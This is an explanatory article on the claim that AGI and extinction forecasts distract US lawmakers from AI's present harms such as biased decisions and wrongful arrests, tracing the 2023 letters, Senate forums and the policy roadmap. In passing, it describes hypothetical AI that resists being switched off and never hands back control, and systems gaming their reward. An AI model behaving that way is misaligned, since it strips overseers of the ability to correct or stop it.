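# The argument that AGI forecasts distract lawmakers from AI's present harms

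## What do critics mean when they call AGI forecasts a distraction?

Since 2023, civil-rights organisations, AI ethics researchers and some legislators have argued that talk of a coming superhuman AI, and of the catastrophes it might cause, leads lawmakers to give less attention to the harms existing systems already do, or to provide less protection against them. This distraction argument is more about politics than technology, so people can accept or reject it whether they expect AI to overtake human abilities within five years or think the prospect absurd.

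### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A single AGI system could, for example, keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its laboratory experiments about as well as its staff do. People differ on exactly what counts as AGI. *Position* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a paper urging researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, calls the topic "highly contested".

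A dated forecast is a prediction that AGI or a similar capability will arrive by a stated year or within a stated number of years. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the European watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, attributes to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman the forecast that AGI could arrive in 2025, a year that has now passed.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from AI, through misuse or loss of control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how misuse might begin, in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. Existential risk is the narrower and worse risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of human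 control over the future. The standard example is a system that outthinks people, resists every attempt to switch it off and never hands control back.

People on both sides of the debate blur the distinction between catastrophic and existential risks. Swoboda and colleagues found that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of the danger, uses "catastrophic" and "existential" as synonyms, and that critics switch between "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". So when a critic dismisses doomsday scenarios, it is often unclear whether they are also dismissing the risk of an AI-assisted chemical attack.

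Present harms are those already documented, such as biased decisions, workplace surveillance, fraud, deepfakes and injury to children using chatbots. One example is a wrongful arrest after face-recognition software misidentifies someone.

### How the dispute became public

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. Days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Signatories including Bengio and Elon Musk asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They worried about "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, but also about propaganda and lost jobs. They also asked for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media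 and liability for harm, so the letter's concerns and demands were more mixed than its reputation suggests.

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the costs and biases of large language models. The paper's authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

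On 31 March, Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the open letter calling for a pause on AI development. They published their reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* includes longer extracts, which list the harms: exploited workers and mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals but objected that hype about imagined digital minds overshadowed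 them.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's social effects, said the focus on hypothetical and long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres objected that the letter's signatories had ignored harm already done, and cited reports of poverty-level pay for the Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic material to improve ChatGPT. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously.

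The second round began on 30 May with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Ted Lieu, a member of the House of Representatives. The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, had anticipated the objection. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address the negative impacts that people already felt, but the statement itself did not mention them.

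Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered in the same article that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to focus only on them.

In June the editors of *Nature* took the critics' side in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors thought that doomsday talk fed a race between nations to build AI and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the editors had assumed, "absurdly", that nobody can worry about two things at once. (Price had signed the pause letter.)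 They also argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that the editors had come nowhere near showing that an AI disaster was improbable enough.

The best-known essay on the critics' side is *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published on 12 August 2023 by Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender (2023). Scientific American printed a version in February 2024 under the headline "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse corporate laboratories of misdirecting "regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and urge policymakers to rely on research into harms that scholars can observe. Two days before the essay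 first appeared, Brauner and Chan (2023) had argued the opposite in *Time*. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they wrote that believing in doomsday risks is no reason to stop talking about present harms.

"AGI forecasts" is a loose label for what the critics of 2023 opposed. They were mostly responding to talk of extinction, or of very powerful AI in general, and neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement contained a dated forecast. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* was among the exceptions, because it objected to long-range forecasting itself. It argued that near-term forecasts of AI are worth making, but that the unknowns grow so fast over longer time spans that planning around long-range forecasts is impractical.

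### The two camps, and the people in both

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned their fears about AI into engineering tasks, such as stopping a system from gaming its reward. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where effort does the most good, has heavily shaped the field. So has longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions now. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers ask whose interests a system serves, and when a system fails they look for the cause in institutions and history as well as in code. In politics they work alongside civil-rights and digital-rights groups such as the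 American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Algorithmic Justice League.

Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two camps. Yet just over half of the researchers with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. One keyword from the other field's list was enough to count, but the result still suggests that the camps are more divided in whom they work with than in what they write about.

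Open hostility is rare in the research literature, so the open letters of 2023 give an unrepresentative picture of the dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort some 3,500 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treat the other field. It classified 95.4% as "disengagement", meaning that they hardly address the other field's concerns. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, and 59 tried to build common ground. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack and less likely to seek common ground.

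Some people belong to both camps. In 2023 the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a main venue for AI ethics, published a statement urging policymakers to use the tools that years of research had already produced. Gebru, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the auditing researcher Deborah Raji signed it. So did Andrew Critch, Vincent Conitzer and Zachary Kenton, who had all signed the pause letter, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the 2026 study, who had signed the extinction statement. Both camps could easily sign it because it covers AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability" and doesn't mention extinction. VentureBeat reported that another signatory, the former Biden administration official Alondra Nelson, cited the view of a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study that present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and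 risks on the horizon" both need urgent attention.

Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the pause letter, while Merve Hickok, also of the Center, signed the FAccT statement. The name of the newer International Association for Safe and Ethical AI reflects a joint agenda of safety and ethics.

### Critics who take long-term risk seriously

Critics can call AGI forecasts a distraction and still believe that advanced AI could be dangerous. AlgorithmWatch states that it takes short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously and wants "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but it rejects AGI as the sole focus. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object to treating AGI as destiny, because an assumption about the future then constrains every policy choice made today. They also distrust surveys that ask AI scientists how likely human-level AI is by 2030, because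 the answers are personal judgments, which carry far less weight than a frequency observed over repeated trials.

In their view, the two agendas could in theory inform each other, but not while longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by a near-infinite number of future people, because no present harm can match the result.

Another researcher, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, objected when the pause letter cited her work. She had co-written a paper arguing that existing AI could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do that. However, according to a 2025 commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks but must also understand the existential threat as AI becomes more general.

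### Two arguments that often travel with it

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made three separate arguments in a short essay for the magazine Undark after the extinction statement. Calo thought the risk of extinction was low, seeing no obvious path from the machine-learning models of 2023 to a machine with hostile intent. This is the argument that the forecasts are false. Calo also suspected that the warnings suited the industry, since discussing a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than repairing bias or pollution, and "Doomsaying is great marketing." This is the argument that companies use the forecasts to win favourable rules. Finally, Calo argued that money and attention are finite, so giving more to speculative risks leaves less for concrete ones.

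Only the claim about finite attention is the distraction argument, and it does not depend on the other two claims. Even if AGI were three years away, a legislature could neglect housing discrimination while preparing for it. Companies could also exaggerate the danger for their own ends without any tenant losing protection. The argument that the forecasts are false also goes out of date fastest, because anyone who makes it now has to make it about much stronger models than the ones Calo was considering.

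The strands are hard to keep apart in practice, because most speakers use several at once. Even the formal reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues lists rising investment and self-serving executives among the ways existential-risk talk distracts. They then reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that more money could support work on both kinds of harm. That seems right as far as it goes, but it answers the suspicion of industry better than it answers the worry about attention. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute.)

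### Where attention counts: how a US bill moves

For lawmakers, the dispute is over two kinds of bill. Frontier-safety bills regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to reduce catastrophic risk. Statutes usually define these models by the computing power or money used to train them. The other bills regulate automated decision systems, software that makes or shapes decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing or benefits. They usually target algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unjustified unequal treatment or outcomes that the software produces.

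Critics who say that bills on future AI risks crowd out bills on present harms are alleging displacement. They mean that efforts to address present harms lose attention, resources or legal protection that they would have had without the focus on future risk. That causal claim is hard to prove because bills often fail for other reasons.

A member of Congress introduces a bill, which goes to a committee. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses testify and take questions, often before a bill has been written. Members' staff and the legislature's own lawyers draft the text, and advocates and lobbyists suggest language. At the markup, the committee debates amendments and votes on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. If it does, and the chamber's leaders make time for it, the full chamber votes. The other chamber must then pass the same text, and the president must sign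 it or Congress must override a veto. Most bills never get out of committee. State legislatures work in much the same way, with a governor in place of the president.

Outside groups can give their views at any stage, usually through a coalition letter, in which organisations jointly tell lawmakers what they support or oppose. These letters are most useful shortly before a markup or a floor vote, when members are about to commit themselves and can still change the text.

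Congress can also pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Some federal laws set only a minimum and let states go further. But if Congress barred states from regulating AI at all, a state would lose both its law against biased hiring software and its frontier-safety law.

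## Who made the argument to Congress, and what did they ask for instead?

In June 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, decided that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He promised a series of "AI Insight Forums", private meetings where invited experts would brief senators before the committees drafted bills. When he announced them, he cited experts who thought the world could be "wholly unrecognizable" in just a few years, a rough timeline for AI's effects in general rather than for AGI.

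Schumer held nine forums that autumn with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Nobody could amend or vote on a bill at the forums, but the critics of doomsday talk, who had spent the spring answering open letters, could now tell senators in person what to legislate instead.

### Who got the seats

Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, listed the guests at each forum for the website Tech Policy Press.

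| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
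| 6 December | National security | 21 |

Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The civil society count includes unions and think tanks, so it covers both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation. Unions had 13 of the first 127 seats, five of them at the workforce forum. The national security forum was probably the most lopsided, with two civil-liberties groups and one union among 21 guests, most of whom came from technology and defense.

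The four forums on jobs, high-impact uses, elections and privacy had 65 guests in total, while the forum on doomsday scenarios had 17. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any part of the doomsday forum, while more than 65 had gone to the first forum. The number of guests is a crude measure of attention, since a senator may remember one alarming remark and forget an afternoon on credit scoring. Still, the schedule suggests that the Senate had not put present harms aside for AGI.

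### The opening forum

The guest list for Schumer's first forum, which included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, drew complaints before the event began. Deborah Raji, the auditing researcher who had signed the FAccT statement, was also invited. She complained on X about a "severe underrepresentation of civil society, academia and advocacy groups", in a post that appears in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the event a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and stayed away. Schumer answered in a floor speech that he had invited "a balanced and diverse group", according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023).

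Roughly 60% of the guests came from well-known technology companies, but Fortune (2023) later wrongly described all the guests as powerful technology executives. The presidents of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and of the teachers' and screenwriters' unions also had seats. So did the heads of UnidosUS, a Latino civil-rights organisation, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national groups.

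Each guest had three minutes. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, reconstructed the discussion from attendees' accounts. Musk and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, raised existential risk, Gates talked about feeding the hungry, and IBM's chief executive opposed licences for AI developers. Raji, the only academic invited, said she had tried to stress harms that were already occurring. She thought the organisers had taken "a lot of care" over balance, but she worried about whose priorities the senators would adopt when writing laws. She named no particular bill in that report.

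Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference, made the distraction argument more directly two days later. In an interview with Haddad (2023), titled *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*, she complained that Musk had grabbed "the headlines and sound bites" by predicting the end of civilisation while ignoring the other ways AI was already affecting people's lives. She was objecting to press coverage, and to talk of doom rather than forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Her complaint may well be fair, because reporters were shut out of the room and had to rely on what the most famous guest told them outside, but it doesn't establish that senators neglected other issues as a result.

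### The laws and powers they wanted

Wiley made her most concrete requests on 27 September, at a Senate Rules Committee hearing on AI and elections. In *Testimony of Maya Wiley Before the U.S. Senate* (2023), she backed two bills. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would require a disclaimer on political ads that use AI-generated images or video. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. She also wanted Congress to direct the Department of Homeland Security to train election officials to detect AI abuses, and to press the Justice Department to enforce voting-rights laws against people who use AI to suppress votes.

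Beyond elections, Wiley asked for five general protections:

- safe and effective systems, developed with the people they affect
- algorithms free of discrimination, with continuous checks
- privacy by design and by default
- notice that AI is in use and an explanation of its impacts
- the right to opt out and reach a human being

The list closely follows the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the Biden White House that had no legal force. Wiley wanted Congress to give them that force. The testimony is good evidence of what a leading critic wanted, but it never mentions AGI, so it doesn't show that AGI forecasts were distracting lawmakers.

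On 17 October, 87 organisations signed a joint letter, which Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023) reproduces. "The risks posed by AI are not theoretical", they wrote, giving as examples hiring tools that screen out disabled applicants, errors that cut people off from public benefits, and wrongful arrests, mostly of Black Americans, after bad face-recognition matches. The signatories asked that future forums, hearings and legislation "center these issues", but they didn't name a bill or mention extinction. A week later Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, asked for more seats for human-rights groups at the remaining forums.

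Speakers at the November forums made more specific requests. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United wanted to require employers to prove that hospital AI is safe and equitable before using it, and to give nurses a legal right to bargain over it. The president of the Communications Workers of America asked for a ban on abusive workplace surveillance and a right to appeal automated decisions to a human. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted tests before and after deployment, modelled on environmental impact assessments. Chris Lewis of the consumer group Public Knowledge asked for a national privacy law and a new regulator for digital platforms. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had a more basic worry, that some products, such as software that analyses videos of job candidates, don't work for anybody. He suggested minimum performance requirements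 for AI that makes consequential decisions.

Schumer seems to have taken in at least some of this. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), he ended the forum on high-impact uses by saying that unchecked bias could do "very real harms", especially in marginalized communities, and that the federal government had to help create guardrails.

Discussion of present harms did lose time at that forum, to companies promoting their existing products. Sixteen guests shared two hours that afternoon, and Dominique Harrison, a racial-equity consultant, told Miller that there wasn't enough time to speak again about discrimination in lending. Several guests, particularly from financial institutions, had talked about the benefits of AI in banking. Several people in the room also said that the head of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, got a notable amount of airtime.

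### The doomsday forum

The forum on 6 December was the only one in the series where the critics had to respond to AGI directly. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, promised to discuss long-term risks "in concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was not to cause panic. He described a push to build AI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god", but gave no date for AGI. He asked how many breakthroughs stood between language models like ChatGPT and a super-intelligent machine, and whether other countries would slow down if the United States did.

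He then gave each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they put on AGI turning out disastrously or well. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about losing control of AI, gave a figure in the double digits but did not think the exact number was useful. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the question because, in his view, the outcome depends on what people decide to do and isn't something to predict like the weather.

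Russell also told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. This is one man's recollection of a closed meeting, and Russell had signed the pause letter. If his account is right, it is some evidence against Ryan Calo's suspicion that companies find doomsaying to be good marketing, because at least some people with money in AI thought it better to tell senators that there was no danger at all.

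Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, gave the clearest version of the distraction argument. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she accepted that a doomsday scenario was "a risk" and "important to take into account". But she argued that scenarios such as an uncontrollable AGI "should not distract Congress" from legislating against harms Americans were already suffering. These included racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil-rights abuses in policing.

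Haven wrote that politicians of the last century were right to fear nuclear war because everyone had seen what nuclear weapons do to people and cities. Haven argued that nobody had comparable evidence of an existential threat from AI, and that claims about hypothetical future threats are "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Haven cited Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*, an essay based on the same argument that nobody can disprove something that has not quite happened yet.

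That objection is stronger against open-ended warnings than against dated forecasts, because a prediction of AGI by 2025 can be checked when the date arrives. Its strength also depends on what AGI means. Haven used the term for "a sentient superintelligence" beyond human control, which is a much more demanding standard than software that matches people at most cognitive work. A senator could agree that the sentient machine is only a thought experiment and still have reason to prepare for the software.

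Haven asked Congress to make developers test and evaluate their systems, report the results, and consult the communities their systems affect. Haven also asked it to require impact assessments, a human in the loop for important decisions, data protection, and disclosure of the data used to train language models, and to preserve the option not to use AI at all where a system proves unsafe, ineffective or discriminatory. Haven did not endorse a particular bill.

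Haven expected these measures to help with catastrophic risk too. Researchers had tested whether AI could help design new poisons and bioweapons, so they understood that danger better, and mandatory testing would reveal others. A reader worried about extinction could most easily accept this part of the case. But some of the measures would help with catastrophic risk more than others. An impact assessment for benefits software examines one use of one system in one agency, whereas a frontier model may be dangerous before anyone uses it. Testing and reporting would be more useful, provided that the law requires testing for dangerous capabilities as well as for bias.

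### Similar words, opposed aims

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-friendly think tank, also thought that apocalyptic talk was getting in the way. "Dogmatic narratives should not drown out pragmatic discussions," Omaar (2023) told the same forum. Haven could have said the same, but the rest of Omaar's argument differs from Haven's.

Omaar described three ways "God-like AI" could lead to disaster: an accident with a badly aligned system, deliberate misuse, and structural disruption, such as AI that destabilizes nuclear deterrence. She compared this fear to the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and halting physics research as a precaution would have been a mistake.

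The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Physicists had good evidence that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions in the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the planet. AGI has no similar track record. Omaar partly concedes this, saying that experts disagree and that policymakers, who can't know which of them is right, will have to "contend with the potential risks of AGI".

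Omaar proposed an institute to watch for AGI, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, build tests for it, and plan whom to notify if a system passed them. Companies would take part voluntarily. Omaar added that the proposal does not depend on AGI being imminent. It would place very little burden on the industry, and it would do nothing for someone a hiring algorithm had rejected. Haven and Omaar both wanted less talk of doomsday, Haven so that Congress would regulate present systems and Omaar so that the discussion of AI could stay practical.

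Okezue Bell spoke for Fidutam, a civil-society group that says it has more than 1,500 members, including young people on low incomes. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* accused the effective altruism movement of directing money towards long-term existential risks, which "diverts support away from groups addressing algorithmic injustice". The claim is more about philanthropy than about legislators' time. It is easier to check than most versions of the distraction argument, because one could count the grants, but Fidutam gave no figures.

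Yet the group did not ask senators to ignore AGI. It consulted the Future of Life Institute about long-term safeguards and had members of Stanford's AI alignment group on its task force. It asked Congress to reject the conflict between the two camps as a "false choice." It argued that biased policing, misinformation and mass surveillance were worth fixing for their own sake, and that fixing them would also help produce AI that people could control. The statement called AGI's arrival date "still speculative" but cited a paper in a footnote that tries to calculate it, so at least one critic in the room had a dated forecast in mind. Bell told Miller that many of the guests expected AGI very soon. They argued more about whether it should be the main disaster to worry about.

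Licensing, the main proposal for controlling powerful AI, also drew doubts from both a critic of the industry and one of its oldest companies. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed that developers of advanced AI get a licence from a federal agency. In the AI Now Institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, the institute's Sarah Myers West predicted a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would let companies carry on without real liability. IBM opposed licensing because it might burden companies, and preferred to leave harms to the courts. Its privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, told participants at one of Schumer's briefings that she did not think AI was an existential risk, according to a colleague's account in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*.

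Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation had a different interest, which was open-source AI. He defended it at the privacy forum and told Miller that people had used "fear about future risks" to attack it in ways that were "possibly self-interested". Members of Congress made the argument too, including Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who used it in a 2024 letter opposing her state's frontier-safety bill.

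A senator could use the complaint that doomsday talk was a distraction to support several different policies: a ban on deceptive election ads, a right to refuse automated decisions, no licensing requirement, or no restrictions on open-source developers.

### What the senators did with it

In May 2024 the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap of 31 pages, including the guest lists. If AGI had captured the Senate's attention, the roadmap would probably reflect it.

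Roll Call found that the roadmap and its accompanying material mentioned existential risks "just once", in a summary of how guests at the December forum had disagreed. That count is correct for the word "existential", but the senators also referred twice to "doomsday scenarios", though they had by then renamed the forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

In the chapter on national security, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group said it wanted intelligence agencies to keep monitoring adversaries' work on AGI. The group noted that people do not agree on what AGI is. It offered no forecast of its own, but encouraged committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

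The senators wrote more about civil rights, but didn't commit to much more. They wrote that existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws must apply to AI, and that a system too opaque to check against those laws "may be unacceptable". They encouraged committees to look for gaps in the law, consider requirements for high-risk uses, and investigate AI in housing. They were cautious about bias, acknowledging that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and suggesting that committees explore how AI affects parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". They were firmer on privacy and supported a strong federal law.

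The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was most definite about funding. It wanted federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with an emergency appropriation to close the gap. According to the senators' summary, every guest at the innovation forum had agreed to that figure.

Civil-society groups, including AI Now, answered the roadmap with a "shadow report". They mainly objected that months of meetings had produced a generous plan to fund AI but few enforceable rules to protect the public from it. This was a complaint about industry's influence, and it could hardly have been one about too much talk of extinction, since the roadmap contained so little.

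People worried about catastrophe were disappointed as well. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and three colleagues had proposed that a federal body oversee the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. He told Roll Call that the United States had taken no regulatory action on such dangers, and that his plan was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses". Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, made more progress with a narrow measure. The House committee's version of the annual defense bill included a provision from him and Representative Sara Jacobs to keep a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

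This fits poorly with the strong form of the distraction argument. If fear of AGI had displaced civil-rights protections in the Senate, the roadmap should have had strong proposals on AGI and weak ones on civil rights. But the senators were tentative about both, and enthusiastic about research funding and competition with China. Doomsday talk may still have deprived the critics of something less visible, such as a few staff members' time, or the public pressure that might have turned "consider" into "require". AI's promise plainly drew more of the senators' attention, though, than either kind of danger.

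### Witnesses who gave dates

Some witnesses at open hearings were more willing than the forum hosts to give dates. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that human-level AI might be two decades or only a few years away. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, told the same subcommittee that AGI could come in as little as three years. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who had answered the pause letter, also testified that day (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). At a June 2025 House hearing on competition with authoritarian states, Jack Clark of Anthropic said he expected transformative AI by about the end of 2026.

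Critics rarely criticized the forecast dates themselves. Haven came fairly close, writing that technological forecasting is "uncertain at best" and gets worse the further ahead one looks. West objected to talk of AGI in general. After Altman and others testified in May 2023, she told The Verge that such talk lets executives "position accountability right out into the future". According to AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, she wanted people to discuss faulty predictive policing, racially biased face recognition and misinformation instead.

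Both objections are weaker against shorter forecasts. If the problem with forecasting is distance, a prediction for next year is the least objectionable kind. An executive who predicts AGI in eighteen months is telling Congress to act during its current term, which doesn't postpone accountability the way a thirty-year forecast does. West could reply that a short deadline crowds the agenda even more, because members who believe it will think everything else can wait. That worry is different from the one she raised in 2023, and it depends on whether members believe the forecast.

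## How could AGI forecasts displace protection against present harms?

Several things have to happen before an AGI forecast can change the law in a way that weakens a job applicant's rights. Most versions of the distraction argument omit these steps.

Swoboda and colleagues tried to fill in the argument's steps. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk raises investment, gives a platform to executives who want self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write proposals about future AI. Another premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. They found the argument "largely unsupported", though they granted that some distraction was possible.

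Their version concerns existential risk in general, with no date attached, and it mixes a worry about lawmakers with complaints about industry. A narrower version fits legislatures better:

1. AGI forecasts lead lawmakers to spend more time, effort or money on future AI.
2. At least some of this comes out of what they would otherwise have spent on present harms.
3. As a result, people get weaker protection against those harms than they would have had.

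If all three are true, AGI forecasts have displaced protection. But any one of them could be false on its own. A committee might hold its AGI hearing in a week when it had nothing else planned, so the hearing would take no time away from present harms. Or it might cancel a hearing on a tenant-screening software bill that never had the votes to pass, so tenants would be no worse off.

### What finite attention proves

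The fullest defence of the second premise is in the Noema essay by the McGill University neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors, one of them a vice president at Google. They wrote that governments "only pass a certain number of laws each year" and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They compared AI extinction to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets little money because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. They were objecting to making extinction a global priority, not to a dated forecast.

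Lawmakers' attention is finite, as the argument assumes, but the extra attention they give AGI could come from issues like highways or cryptocurrency rather than from AI's present harms.

Richards and his co-authors also claimed that prioritising existential risk may hamper work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This asymmetry has to come from what the work achieves, not from finite attention, because an hour spent on tenant screening is also an hour not spent on AGI. In their view, teaching people to resist AI scams would also help protect them from manipulation by a superintelligence, while predicting a superintelligence's tactics gives regulators nothing concrete to do. This is plausible for scams but much less so for tests of whether a model can help design a pathogen, because nobody would develop such tests while fixing biased lending software.

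The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* with Connelly in 2023 and expanded the reply a year later in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). He accepted that time and money are limited, but argued that this favours addressing short-term and long-term risks together rather than in separate specialisms. He also tried to estimate how small a risk must be before people can ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and Price treated that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity.

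By that standard, even a critic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand has to take it seriously. Taking it seriously could mean one committee hearing or twenty. Price has a good answer to calls for lawmakers to drop the subject, such as *Nature*'s headline, but he doesn't show that taking it up leaves protection against present harms unaffected. Still, if he is right about the stakes, some displacement might be justified.

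### An invented example: the committee's hearings

Suppose a committee holds 10 hearings on AI in a year, 6 of them on present harms. Prominent researchers then warn that AGI is close, and the next year the committee holds 16 hearings, 8 of them on present harms. The last row of the table shows what would have happened in the second year if the committee had only had time for 10 hearings.

| | AI hearings | On present harms | Share |
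|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| After, with more hearings | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| After, with no extra hearings | 10 | 5 | 50% |

A critic could truthfully complain that the share of a committee's hearings devoted to present harms had fallen from 60% to 50%, even if the committee's chair could correctly reply that the number of those hearings had risen by a third.

The distraction argument depends on the number of hearings about present harms rather than their share of all hearings. The share falls equally in both scenarios, but the number rises by two in one and falls by one in the other. A tenant rejected by faulty software is no worse off because the committee also held eight hearings on something else.

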